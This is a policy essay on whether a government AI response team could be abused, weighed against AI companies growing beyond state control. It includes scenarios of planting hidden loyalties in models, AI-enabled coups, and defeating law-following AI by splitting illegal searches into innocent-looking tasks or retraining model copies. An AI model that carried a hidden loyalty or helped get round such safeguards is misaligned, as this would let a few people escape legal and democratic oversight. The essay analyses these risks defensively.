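The four premises all describe a state that is too strong. Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier also consider the danger of a state that is too weak in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. The paper builds on *The Narrow Corridor*, in which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only where the state and society are both strong and keep each other in check.

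If the state becomes more powerful than society, it becomes a "despotic Leviathan", which can make and enforce rules but isn't accountable to anyone. If it is too weak, it becomes an "absent Leviathan", which can't protect people from each other. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), which uses AI to place countries in these categories, puts China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 among the despotic cases and the Democratic Republic of the Congo among the absent ones. It finds that the United States and Britain stay in the corridor. These results illustrate the book's categories more than they provide independent evidence for them, since the models' training data probably included a good deal about the book.

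Bullock and colleagues think AGI could push a free country out of the corridor on either side. A government could automate decisions that now leave officials some discretion, so that no inspector or caseworker can soften a harsh rule. It could also watch far more people than its staff could follow. But if companies and private groups get powerful AI faster than the state does, they may be able to ignore its rules or protect people better than it can, and citizens may no longer see why they should obey the state.

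They trace both dangers through the decisions of individual officials, the structure of agencies and the way voters influence governments. An agency that replaces its middle managers with AI, for example, may work faster but lose people who could have noticed and questioned a bad order. An agency that refuses to use AI may become so slow compared with private firms that the public loses confidence in it. A response team could make either mistake, so keeping it small and limiting its use of AI is not a complete answer.

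### A company that nobody can stop

Supporters of a response team argue that power is already concentrated, because a few companies control the most capable AI. People who fear such a team usually compare it with a world in which power stays dispersed. Each mechanism in *AI-Enabled Coups* applies to these companies at least as well as to a government. A developer's leaders get access to new models first, decide whom the models obey, and are best placed to plant a hidden loyalty in them. They could do this to models supplied to the army, so they would not need an army of their own.

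The usual checks on a chief executive are weaker than they look. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave, and in less than a week he returned with a mostly new board. The board may well have been wrong about him, but it had the legal power to remove him and could not make the removal last. Employees might also check a bad leader by refusing to work for him, but in this case they used the threat of leaving to support him.

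Private individuals can also decide public questions. In September 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk to switch on his company's Starlink satellite internet around Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He refused, saying he did not want to be complicit in a major escalation. Whether or not he was right, his refusal limited what an army at war could do, and no voter, judge or general could overrule it.

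By the early nineteenth century, the East India Company ruled much of India and had an army of around 200,000 soldiers, larger than Britain's own. Parliament began to supervise the company in 1773 but did not take over its territories until 1858, after a large rebellion. Few people in London understood what the company was doing, and many members of Parliament had a financial interest in it. An AI company could become hard to supervise for similar reasons if its models wrote much of a government's software and advised many members of that government.

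Competition and voluntary promises may not be enough either. Leading developers have published thresholds at which they will take extra precautions, but these differ between companies. Mengesha and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that pressure to keep up with rivals tends to defeat voluntary restraint. They want states to be able to verify and enforce these commitments, which requires officials who understand the models.

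The claim that there is "no effective check" overstates how things stand in 2026. Today's chief executives live in countries with police forces, and their data centres need electricity, chips and staff. A court can jail a manager who defies it, and the government can cut off the power. Anthropic obeyed a letter that it thought was mistaken. The claim could become true if AI lets a company defend itself, by hacking the agencies that investigate it or by making itself so useful to the army and the banks that nobody dares to shut it down. The two sides disagree mainly about how soon this might happen, which nobody can measure yet.

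A response team might also be the wrong tool for a company that gains power slowly and legally. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, no response function was indispensable in one of the scenarios of concentrated power. They suggest that their list of functions may be incomplete, or that the problem may not be an emergency. A company that buys influence over ten years is probably a matter for competition law and voters.

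In the same pilot, scenarios that threaten humanity's existence called for more functions than global catastrophes did, and the extra functions were all forms of containment, meaning the power to stop computing, models, deployed services or infrastructure. A state would most need these powers against a company it could not otherwise stop. A president could also use them to ruin a company that would not cooperate with him, or to switch off the AI that his opponents rely on. The pilot's ratings are tentative, but any way of stopping a runaway company would probably also work on an innocent one.

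### The same law under another government

Suppose Congress creates a team of 200 people. The team may demand the records of any AI account it suspects was used in a serious attack. It may also order a developer to close an account or withdraw a model, and a judge reviews the order within 72 hours. The team runs leading models without safeguards on its own computers. For a few years it works well and saves several hospitals from attacks.

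The team could come under the control of the government the reader trusts least. Two weeks before an election, its new head could announce that the opposition's AI agents, which phone voters and answer their questions, are part of a foreign influence campaign. The team could then demand the organisers' conversations with their chatbots and close the accounts. If a judge found no evidence of foreign involvement and reopened the accounts after three days, the head could issue a new order citing a suspected cyberattack.

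The campaign has lost most of a week and may lose another. The government has also read the campaign's strategy, private polling and perhaps some embarrassing personal questions, and no judge can make officials forget them. The team's models searched the conversations, so only the head and a few loyal staff needed to know which ones he was looking for. All four premises hold in this story.

Without the team, that government would still have the FBI, sanctions and export-control letters. But it would need a warrant to read the conversations and would have trouble finding people who could search them in time. Advocates of a response team say a government cannot improvise one in a few weeks. If they are right, a bad government can't either, and the lack of a team would give its opponents some real protection.

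In the other half of the experiment, the government is honest but has no response team. The head of an AI company uses an unreleased model to break into the email of legislators who want to restrict him. A worried employee tells the FBI, which gets a warrant for the model's logs. The company hands over millions of entries, but someone has removed the important ones, and the agents can't tell. The company says that a rogue engineer was responsible and has since left.

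Officials tell the company to shut the model down while they investigate, but its lawyers correctly point out that no statute requires this. The officials could arrest the chief executive, but they can't yet prove that he knew about the misuse. They could persuade the electricity supplier to cut off his data centres, but several hospitals also rely on them. Meanwhile, some legislators begin to change their minds about the bill, possibly because someone is using the contents of their email to pressure them.

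Opponents of a response team have to accept this outcome or say who else would have noticed the missing entries. An inquiry by Congress could take months, and rival companies would have seen nothing. Of the things the government lacked, a few engineers who knew what complete logs look like would have been the most useful. The government also needed the power to shut a model down, but the scheme went on for weeks, so waiting a day for a judge's approval would have done little harm.

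In the election story, by contrast, the worst damage came from secret access to people's conversations and from orders that took effect before a judge had seen them. The two fears therefore conflict only partly, because a state could have much of the expertise it needs against a company without all the powers that make the team dangerous to the opposition. They conflict when an attack moves so fast that three hours in court would matter, because the government then has to trust somebody to act before a judge has reviewed the order.

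A response team might not stop misuse if a distrusted government and the AI company were on the same side. The company's head could offer the president a model that obeys him personally, in return for protection from investigation. The team would have the expertise to notice and the legal power to intervene, but its head would answer to the president.

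## Ways to limit the team's power

Congress could put limits on the hypothetical team of 200 people before giving it any power over AI companies. Most of the proposed safeguards would restrain a careless analyst or an ambitious director, but fewer would restrain the president who chose that director. Nearly all the safeguards would use some time or money that could otherwise go into stopping attacks.

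### A narrow law with an expiry date

The law that creates the team could list what the team may do and when. For example, it might let the team act only on attacks that involve AI and threaten lives or critical infrastructure, and only by taking a few listed steps, such as ordering a developer to close an account. If the team demanded a political party's chatbot conversations from a developer, the developer could refuse and would probably win in court. The law could also expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

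This limit mainly guards against what happened at the FBI, whose targets gradually spread from foreign agents to domestic critics. It would barely slow the team, though staff might hesitate in a case like the Hugging Face intrusion, when nobody yet knew the cause. Officials can get around the limit by interpreting the law broadly. After the September 11 attacks, the NSA collected Americans' phone records in bulk under a provision that covered only records "relevant" to an investigation. An appeals court rejected that interpretation in May 2015, and Congress ended the bulk collection weeks later, when the provision's expiry forced a vote.

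If the team's powers expire on a set date, anyone who wants to keep them has to make the case for renewal. Congress tightened the FBI's rules for searching Section 702 data in 2024, when the programme would otherwise have expired. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) describes a staff review by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, published just before the next deadline. The review found that the FBI complied with the newest rules 98.5 percent of the time and made about 7,400 searches for information about Americans in 2025, still far fewer than before the 2024 rules. These favourable findings call for some caution, because the president had already removed the board's Democratic members. The staff also worried that agents had become reluctant to make proper searches. An AI team that became similarly reluctant could fail to warn a hospital of a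 threat.

Renewal deadlines can end useful powers too, as happened both times the cyber information-sharing law lapsed. Legislators may also renew almost any power just after an attack.

### Separate offices to detect, decide and act

Congress could have the team's analysts find attacks, another office decide whether to close an account, and the FBI or the developer carry out the decision. The director of the National Counterterrorism Center already works under a similar limit. Dividing the work this way would mean that a corrupt order needed help from people in three places, any of whom might object. It would also make it harder to favour one company, because the analysts who see its rivals' secrets could not issue orders against those rivals.

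Handovers between the three offices might take an hour in total if the offices have rehearsed, and much longer if they haven't. A leader could get around the division of power by appointing loyal people to all three. In the United States, the president oversees all three offices unless one is a court.

### The surveillance court

In 1978, after the Church Committee's report, Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve wiretaps of suspected foreign agents inside the United States. Its judges come from the ordinary federal courts, meet in secret and usually hear only the government's side. By the end of 2012 they had approved about 34,000 applications and rejected 11.

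These figures, which make the court look like a rubber stamp, leave out applications that the government changed under pressure. Reggie Walton, who then led the court, told senators that its questions had led to substantial changes in about a quarter of the applications in one three-month period of 2013.

But the court depends on what officials tell it. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign, all of which judges had approved. Since 2015 the court has been able to appoint an outside lawyer to argue against the government in important cases. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, reports that the court limited what the NSA could pass on after one such lawyer warned that the vetting of travellers could expose Americans' identities. The blog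 suggests that the limits may go too far.

In the worst failure, the government did not ask the court at all. From October 2001, President Bush had the NSA intercept some Americans' international calls without warrants, although such interception was supposed to happen only under the 1978 law. The New York Times revealed the program four years later. Telephone companies had cooperated, and in 2008 Congress protected them from lawsuits.

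A court overseeing an AI team would face the same danger. Congress could reduce it by denying legal protection to any company that obeys an order no judge has approved, except in a narrowly defined emergency. The company's lawyers would then have a strong reason to insist on seeing a judge's signature.

### From 1:00 to 5:30 in the afternoon

In June 2026, officials gave Anthropic an ultimatum at 1:00 pm, and their letter arrived at about 5:30. Suppose another official wants a model withdrawn on the same timetable, but the law requires a written reason and a judge's approval. In this example, the times between 1:00 and 5:30 are invented.

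At 1:00 pm the official phones the developer and a duty judge, who is on call day and night, as some judges already are for urgent warrants. By 1:45 he has sent them both a page describing the danger, the evidence and the order he wants. In it he also explains why closing a few accounts wouldn't be enough and states whether rival models can do the same thing, which would help to expose favouritism. The developer has until 2:30 to reply. The judge then hears both sides by video, with help from a security-cleared engineer who works for the court, and rules by 4:30.

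With a judge, the order therefore goes out an hour earlier, because the officials would otherwise have spent the afternoon arguing. If they had been ready to act at 1:00, the same process would have delayed them by three and a half hours. Attackers have taken over a company's cloud systems in less time than that, so the law also needs an emergency procedure. Under it, the official could issue the order at 1:45, as soon as he had written down his reason, and the order would lapse after 72 hours unless a judge confirmed it.

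| Safeguard | Delay if officials are ready at 1:00 pm | Delay if they need until 5:30 pm anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Written reason | 45 minutes | None |
| Duty judge's approval, including the written reason | 3.5 hours | None |
| Review within 72 hours | None | None |

The June order went out on a Friday, so a 72-hour limit would have brought it before a judge by Monday evening, 15 days before the government lifted the last restrictions. Britain has a similar rule for urgent surveillance warrants, which a judicial commissioner must review within three working days. A commissioner who refuses approval can order the destruction of material collected under the warrant.

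But officials will remember what they have read even after the copies are destroyed. The emergency route should therefore cover only orders to stop something, such as an order to close an account, since a judge can undo those. The team should need approval before it reads private conversations. It could order the company to preserve the records in the meantime, which protects the evidence without revealing it.

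Officials could misuse the 72 hours by issuing a new order each time the last one expired, as the imaginary director did before the election. A second order against the same target should therefore need a judge's approval in advance. Lawmakers may also extend the 72-hour period. The 1978 surveillance law gave the attorney general 24 hours to seek approval for an emergency wiretap, and Congress raised this to 72 hours in 2001 and to seven days in 2008.

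A determined official may threaten the company by phone instead of issuing an order. If the company then withdraws its model, the judge has nothing to review. The law could let the company ask the duty judge to treat such a call as an order, but a company that wants government contracts may prefer to keep quiet.

### A firewall around threat data

A team that studies attackers' chatbot conversations will also come across tax evasion, drug use and plans for protests. A firewall like the one around Hersman's proposed centre would keep police and regulators from using this material. Innocent people would then have less to fear from a false alarm, and police couldn't use the team to avoid getting a warrant. Hersman would also add safe harbours that reduce the legal risk for companies that share information in good faith.

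A complete firewall would be too strict for a response team, because the FBI has to arrest the hospital attacker. In August 2001, an FBI agent in New York asked to join the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, a future 9/11 hijacker. Headquarters told him he couldn't, because rules separated criminal investigators from intelligence work. The 9/11 Commission concluded that officials had misunderstood those rules.

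A better firewall would let the team pass on evidence of a short list of serious crimes once a judge had agreed. Requiring a judge's approval would cause little delay, because the team could warn the hospitals and have the account closed before the FBI learned the suspect's name. Police might still evade the firewall by using a secret tip and then pretending to have found the suspect some other way. Reuters reported in 2013 that a unit of the Drug Enforcement Administration had trained agents to do this. Requiring prosecutors to tell defendants how a case really began would help if the prosecutors complied.

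### Logs that officials cannot quietly change

Every time a member of the team opened a company's records, the computer could log who did it, when and under what authority. To make tampering detectable, it would compute a short "fingerprint" for each entry from the entry itself and the previous entry's fingerprint, and send the latest one to an inspector and a court every hour. If somebody later altered an old entry, its fingerprint and all the later ones would change and no longer match the copies held by the inspector and the court.

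Logging each of the team's searches delays it by a fraction of a second. The log would be good for exposing mass surveillance, since thousands of searches are hard to explain away, and it would discourage an analyst from looking up an ex-wife or a senator. But it would miss any search that nobody logged, so the developer should keep its own list of the team's requests for the inspector to compare with the log.

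An earlier abuse shows why that second list matters. Between 2003 and 2005 the FBI sent telephone companies more than 700 letters requesting records, citing an emergency and promising that a subpoena would follow. It took an independent review by the Justice Department's inspector general to establish that there was often no emergency, that the subpoenas often did not exist, and that the FBI had kept poor records of the letters.

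### Inspectors and boards that a president can dismiss

In 1978 Congress created inspectors general in 12 federal agencies to investigate those agencies from within, and it has added many more since. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. That September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that he had broken the law by dismissing the eight who sued. She didn't reinstate them, because he could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

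He also removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes. The board had shown that it could be independent when it concluded in 2014 that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records lacked a sound legal basis. The removals left the board with one Republican and too few members to take official decisions, according to Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States*.

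Two of the members sued, and in May 2025 Judge Walton, the former head of the surveillance court, ruled for them. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* quotes his warning that the board would otherwise be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee". On July 1 an appeals court suspended his ruling because the board's statute does not clearly limit the president's power to remove members, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Mathur-Ashton's *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (2026) reported on November 17 that the members' lawyer had since told the court that Congress showed its intention to limit that power by moving the board out of the president's executive office. The court did not appear to have decided the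 case by late November.

Clearer wording might not help a team that gives orders. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that Congress could not stop the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court treats an agency as executive whenever it carries out a law against private parties. Ordering a company to withdraw a model would surely count as doing so. The Court kept the protection from removal for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's distinct history, which an AI team would not share.

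Congress can still decide how such a body works. The Congressional Research Service lists options including Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision, and a supermajority vote that would require support from the minority party. These rules would slow the team down, and it might be unable to act in an emergency if it had too many vacancies.

A quorum rule prevents orders from being approved when the president has emptied the board that must approve them, but it also lets him silence an inspecting body, such as the privacy board, by removing its members. In 2026 he removed every member of the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission (Blacksberg 2026, *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?*). An AI team's orders should therefore require a quorum, while any single inspector should be able to publish a finding.

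Ordinary staff have somewhat better protection, but that protection is also being challenged. Hundreds of officials have lost their jobs since 2025 on the theory that the Constitution lets the president ignore civil service law, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*. In March 2026, the board that hears federal employees' appeals accepted that theory in the case of two dismissed immigration judges. The board itself is not very independent, since an appeals court had upheld the president's dismissal of one of its members three months earlier, according to Michigan Public's *Appeals court hands Trump a victory* (2025).

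In October, Judge Jesse Furman rejected the theory in a case brought by Maurene Comey, a dismissed prosecutor (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). Another appeals court has required the CIA to let some dismissed officers appeal (Lyskawa, 2026, *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*). The immigration judges' case may reach the Supreme Court. Until it is settled, an engineer on the AI team who refused an illegal order could not be sure of keeping his job.

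### Committees that hear what they are told

The Church Committee also led to permanent intelligence committees in the Senate (1976) and the House (1977). A president can't dismiss their members, and the committees help control the agencies' budgets. The Senate committee spent years examining the CIA's detention and torture of terrorism suspects and published a damning summary in 2014. The CIA's own inspector general confirmed that agency employees had improperly searched computers the committee's staff were using for that work.

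The committees are weaker when the executive hides things from them. In January 1986 President Reagan told the CIA not to inform Congress of secret arms sales to Iran, and a Lebanese magazine revealed them that November. A few senior members of Congress heard about the warrantless wiretaps after 2001, but one of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, complained in a letter to the vice president that he couldn't evaluate the programme because he was not allowed to consult his staff or a lawyer.

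A few senators would find an AI programme even harder to judge without help, so the committee would need its own security-cleared engineers and direct access to the team's logs. Its review would not delay the team's emergency work because it would happen afterwards.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

In the election story, the director needed few accomplices because AI models searched the opposition's conversations. Models that refused would restore some of the protection that reluctant officials used to provide. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. They should refuse illegal instructions, and they should not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. The article calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen".

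O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who punishes an inmate by secretly stopping his medicine, so that he loses his sight. The inmate can sue a human warden. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same, the inmate might have nobody to sue, because an AI system isn't a "person" under the relevant statute and the state may be immune. The agent also has no career or freedom to lose. They would therefore keep AI agents out of certain government jobs unless someone had shown that the agents followed the law rigorously.

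The response team would still need, for its tests, some models without safeguards. It could keep those on isolated machines with no access to real people's records, and allow only law-following agents to read records or draft orders. An inspector would test each approved version and check that its digital fingerprint matches that of the version in use.

This would slow the team down whenever an agent refused something lawful and a human lawyer had to step in. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at a workshop of more than 40 scholars discussed that problem and some deeper ones. Laws are often vague, and somebody has to decide whether an agent should follow their wording or their purpose. Legislators may also have written some laws assuming that nobody would enforce them every time. But few participants disputed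 that lawsuits would restrain the government's AI agents less than they restrain its human officials, which is the main argument for building the limits into the agents.

Having AI agents obey the law may not be enough, either. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an act can be harmless when a person does it and harmful when AI does it at great speed or scale. A law-following agent could still track millions of people using location data the government bought legally.

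Officials could defeat the safeguard in several ways. They could divide an illegal search into innocent-looking tasks, as the GTG-1002 hackers did with their attacks when using Claude, or retrain a copy of the model if they held its weights. They could also obtain a legal opinion approving what they wanted to do. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers told the CIA that waterboarding was lawful, and an agent that treated the department's view as final would have accepted that opinion. The workshop discussed letting agents predict what a court would decide, which seems safer in such cases, though a court may never have ruled on anything similar.

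### Civilian control

Whether the NSA or CAISI tests models also matters for preventing abuse. The NSA's director also commands the military's cyber force, according to Horizon, so the same officer helps decide which models are dangerous and leads people who could use them as weapons. Intelligence agencies also keep most of their work secret. A civilian team could publish more and would have less reason to keep an exploitable flaw secret, so civilian control is a modest protection against mass surveillance and a military seizure of power.

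The drawback is that civilian staff may wait hours for an intelligence agency to produce a version of a secret report that they are allowed to read. Civilian agencies can also abuse their power, as the FBI did with COINTELPRO. A president could put a loyalist in charge of the team, or borrow intelligence officers to do the real work.

### AI for courts, legislatures and rival agencies

If only the response team has the best AI for finding flaws, everyone else has to trust the team. Congress could require developers that give the team a model to offer the same version, with suitable safeguards, to the courts, the legislature, inspectors and other agencies. These bodies could use it to protect their own networks and check the team's claims. For example, an engineer working for a judge could test within an hour whether a jailbreak was as serious as an official said.

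Giving judges and legislators the same AI tools as the team is one of the few safeguards aimed directly at a seizure of control. It wouldn't slow an emergency response, but more copies would give thieves more places to steal from. Judges and legislators would need staff who could use the tools, and Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 to save money. The executive could also press a developer to give everyone else a weaker version, so recipients would need to compare their results with the team's.

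### Against a head of government

A president can replace the people in charge of detection, decisions and inspection, move the work to an intelligence agency, and order staff to ignore the firewall. These safeguards therefore restrain officials only as long as the president wants them restrained or doesn't care enough to interfere.

The safeguards that might hold against a president who misuses the team rely on people he can't dismiss. Judges can refuse to issue an order, and companies can refuse to act without one. An expiry date ends the team's powers even if Congress is too divided to act. Courts and legislators who have their own AI tools don't have to ask the president for them. The strongest measure is probably to avoid collecting the data or copying the model, since he can't misuse what the government doesn't have.

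None of these safeguards is certain to work. Bush bypassed the surveillance court, and the telephone companies helped him. In Britain, a prime minister with a loyal majority in Parliament could repeal any of these laws. The ratings below are judgements that assume the government carries out each safeguard properly.

| Safeguard | Targeting opponents | Mass surveillance | Favouring one company | Seizing control | Would it hold against a determined head of government? |
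|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow law with an expiry date | Some help | Strong | Little | Some help | Partly, if the legislature won't renew it |
| Separate bodies to detect, decide and act | Some help | Some help | Some help | Some help | No, unless one is a court |
| Judge's approval, or review within 72 hours | Strong | Strong, if approval comes first | Some help | Some help | Partly, if companies insist on it |
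| Firewall around threat data | Strong | Some help | Little | Little | No |
| Tamper-evident logs and an inspector | Some help | Strong | Some help | Little | Only if a court or legislature can also read them |
| Law-following AI | Some help | Some help | Little | Some help | Only while he cannot retrain or replace it |
| Civilian control | Little | Some help | Little | Some help | No |
| Equal access to defensive AI | Little | Little | Some help | Strong | Partly, if developers keep supplying it |
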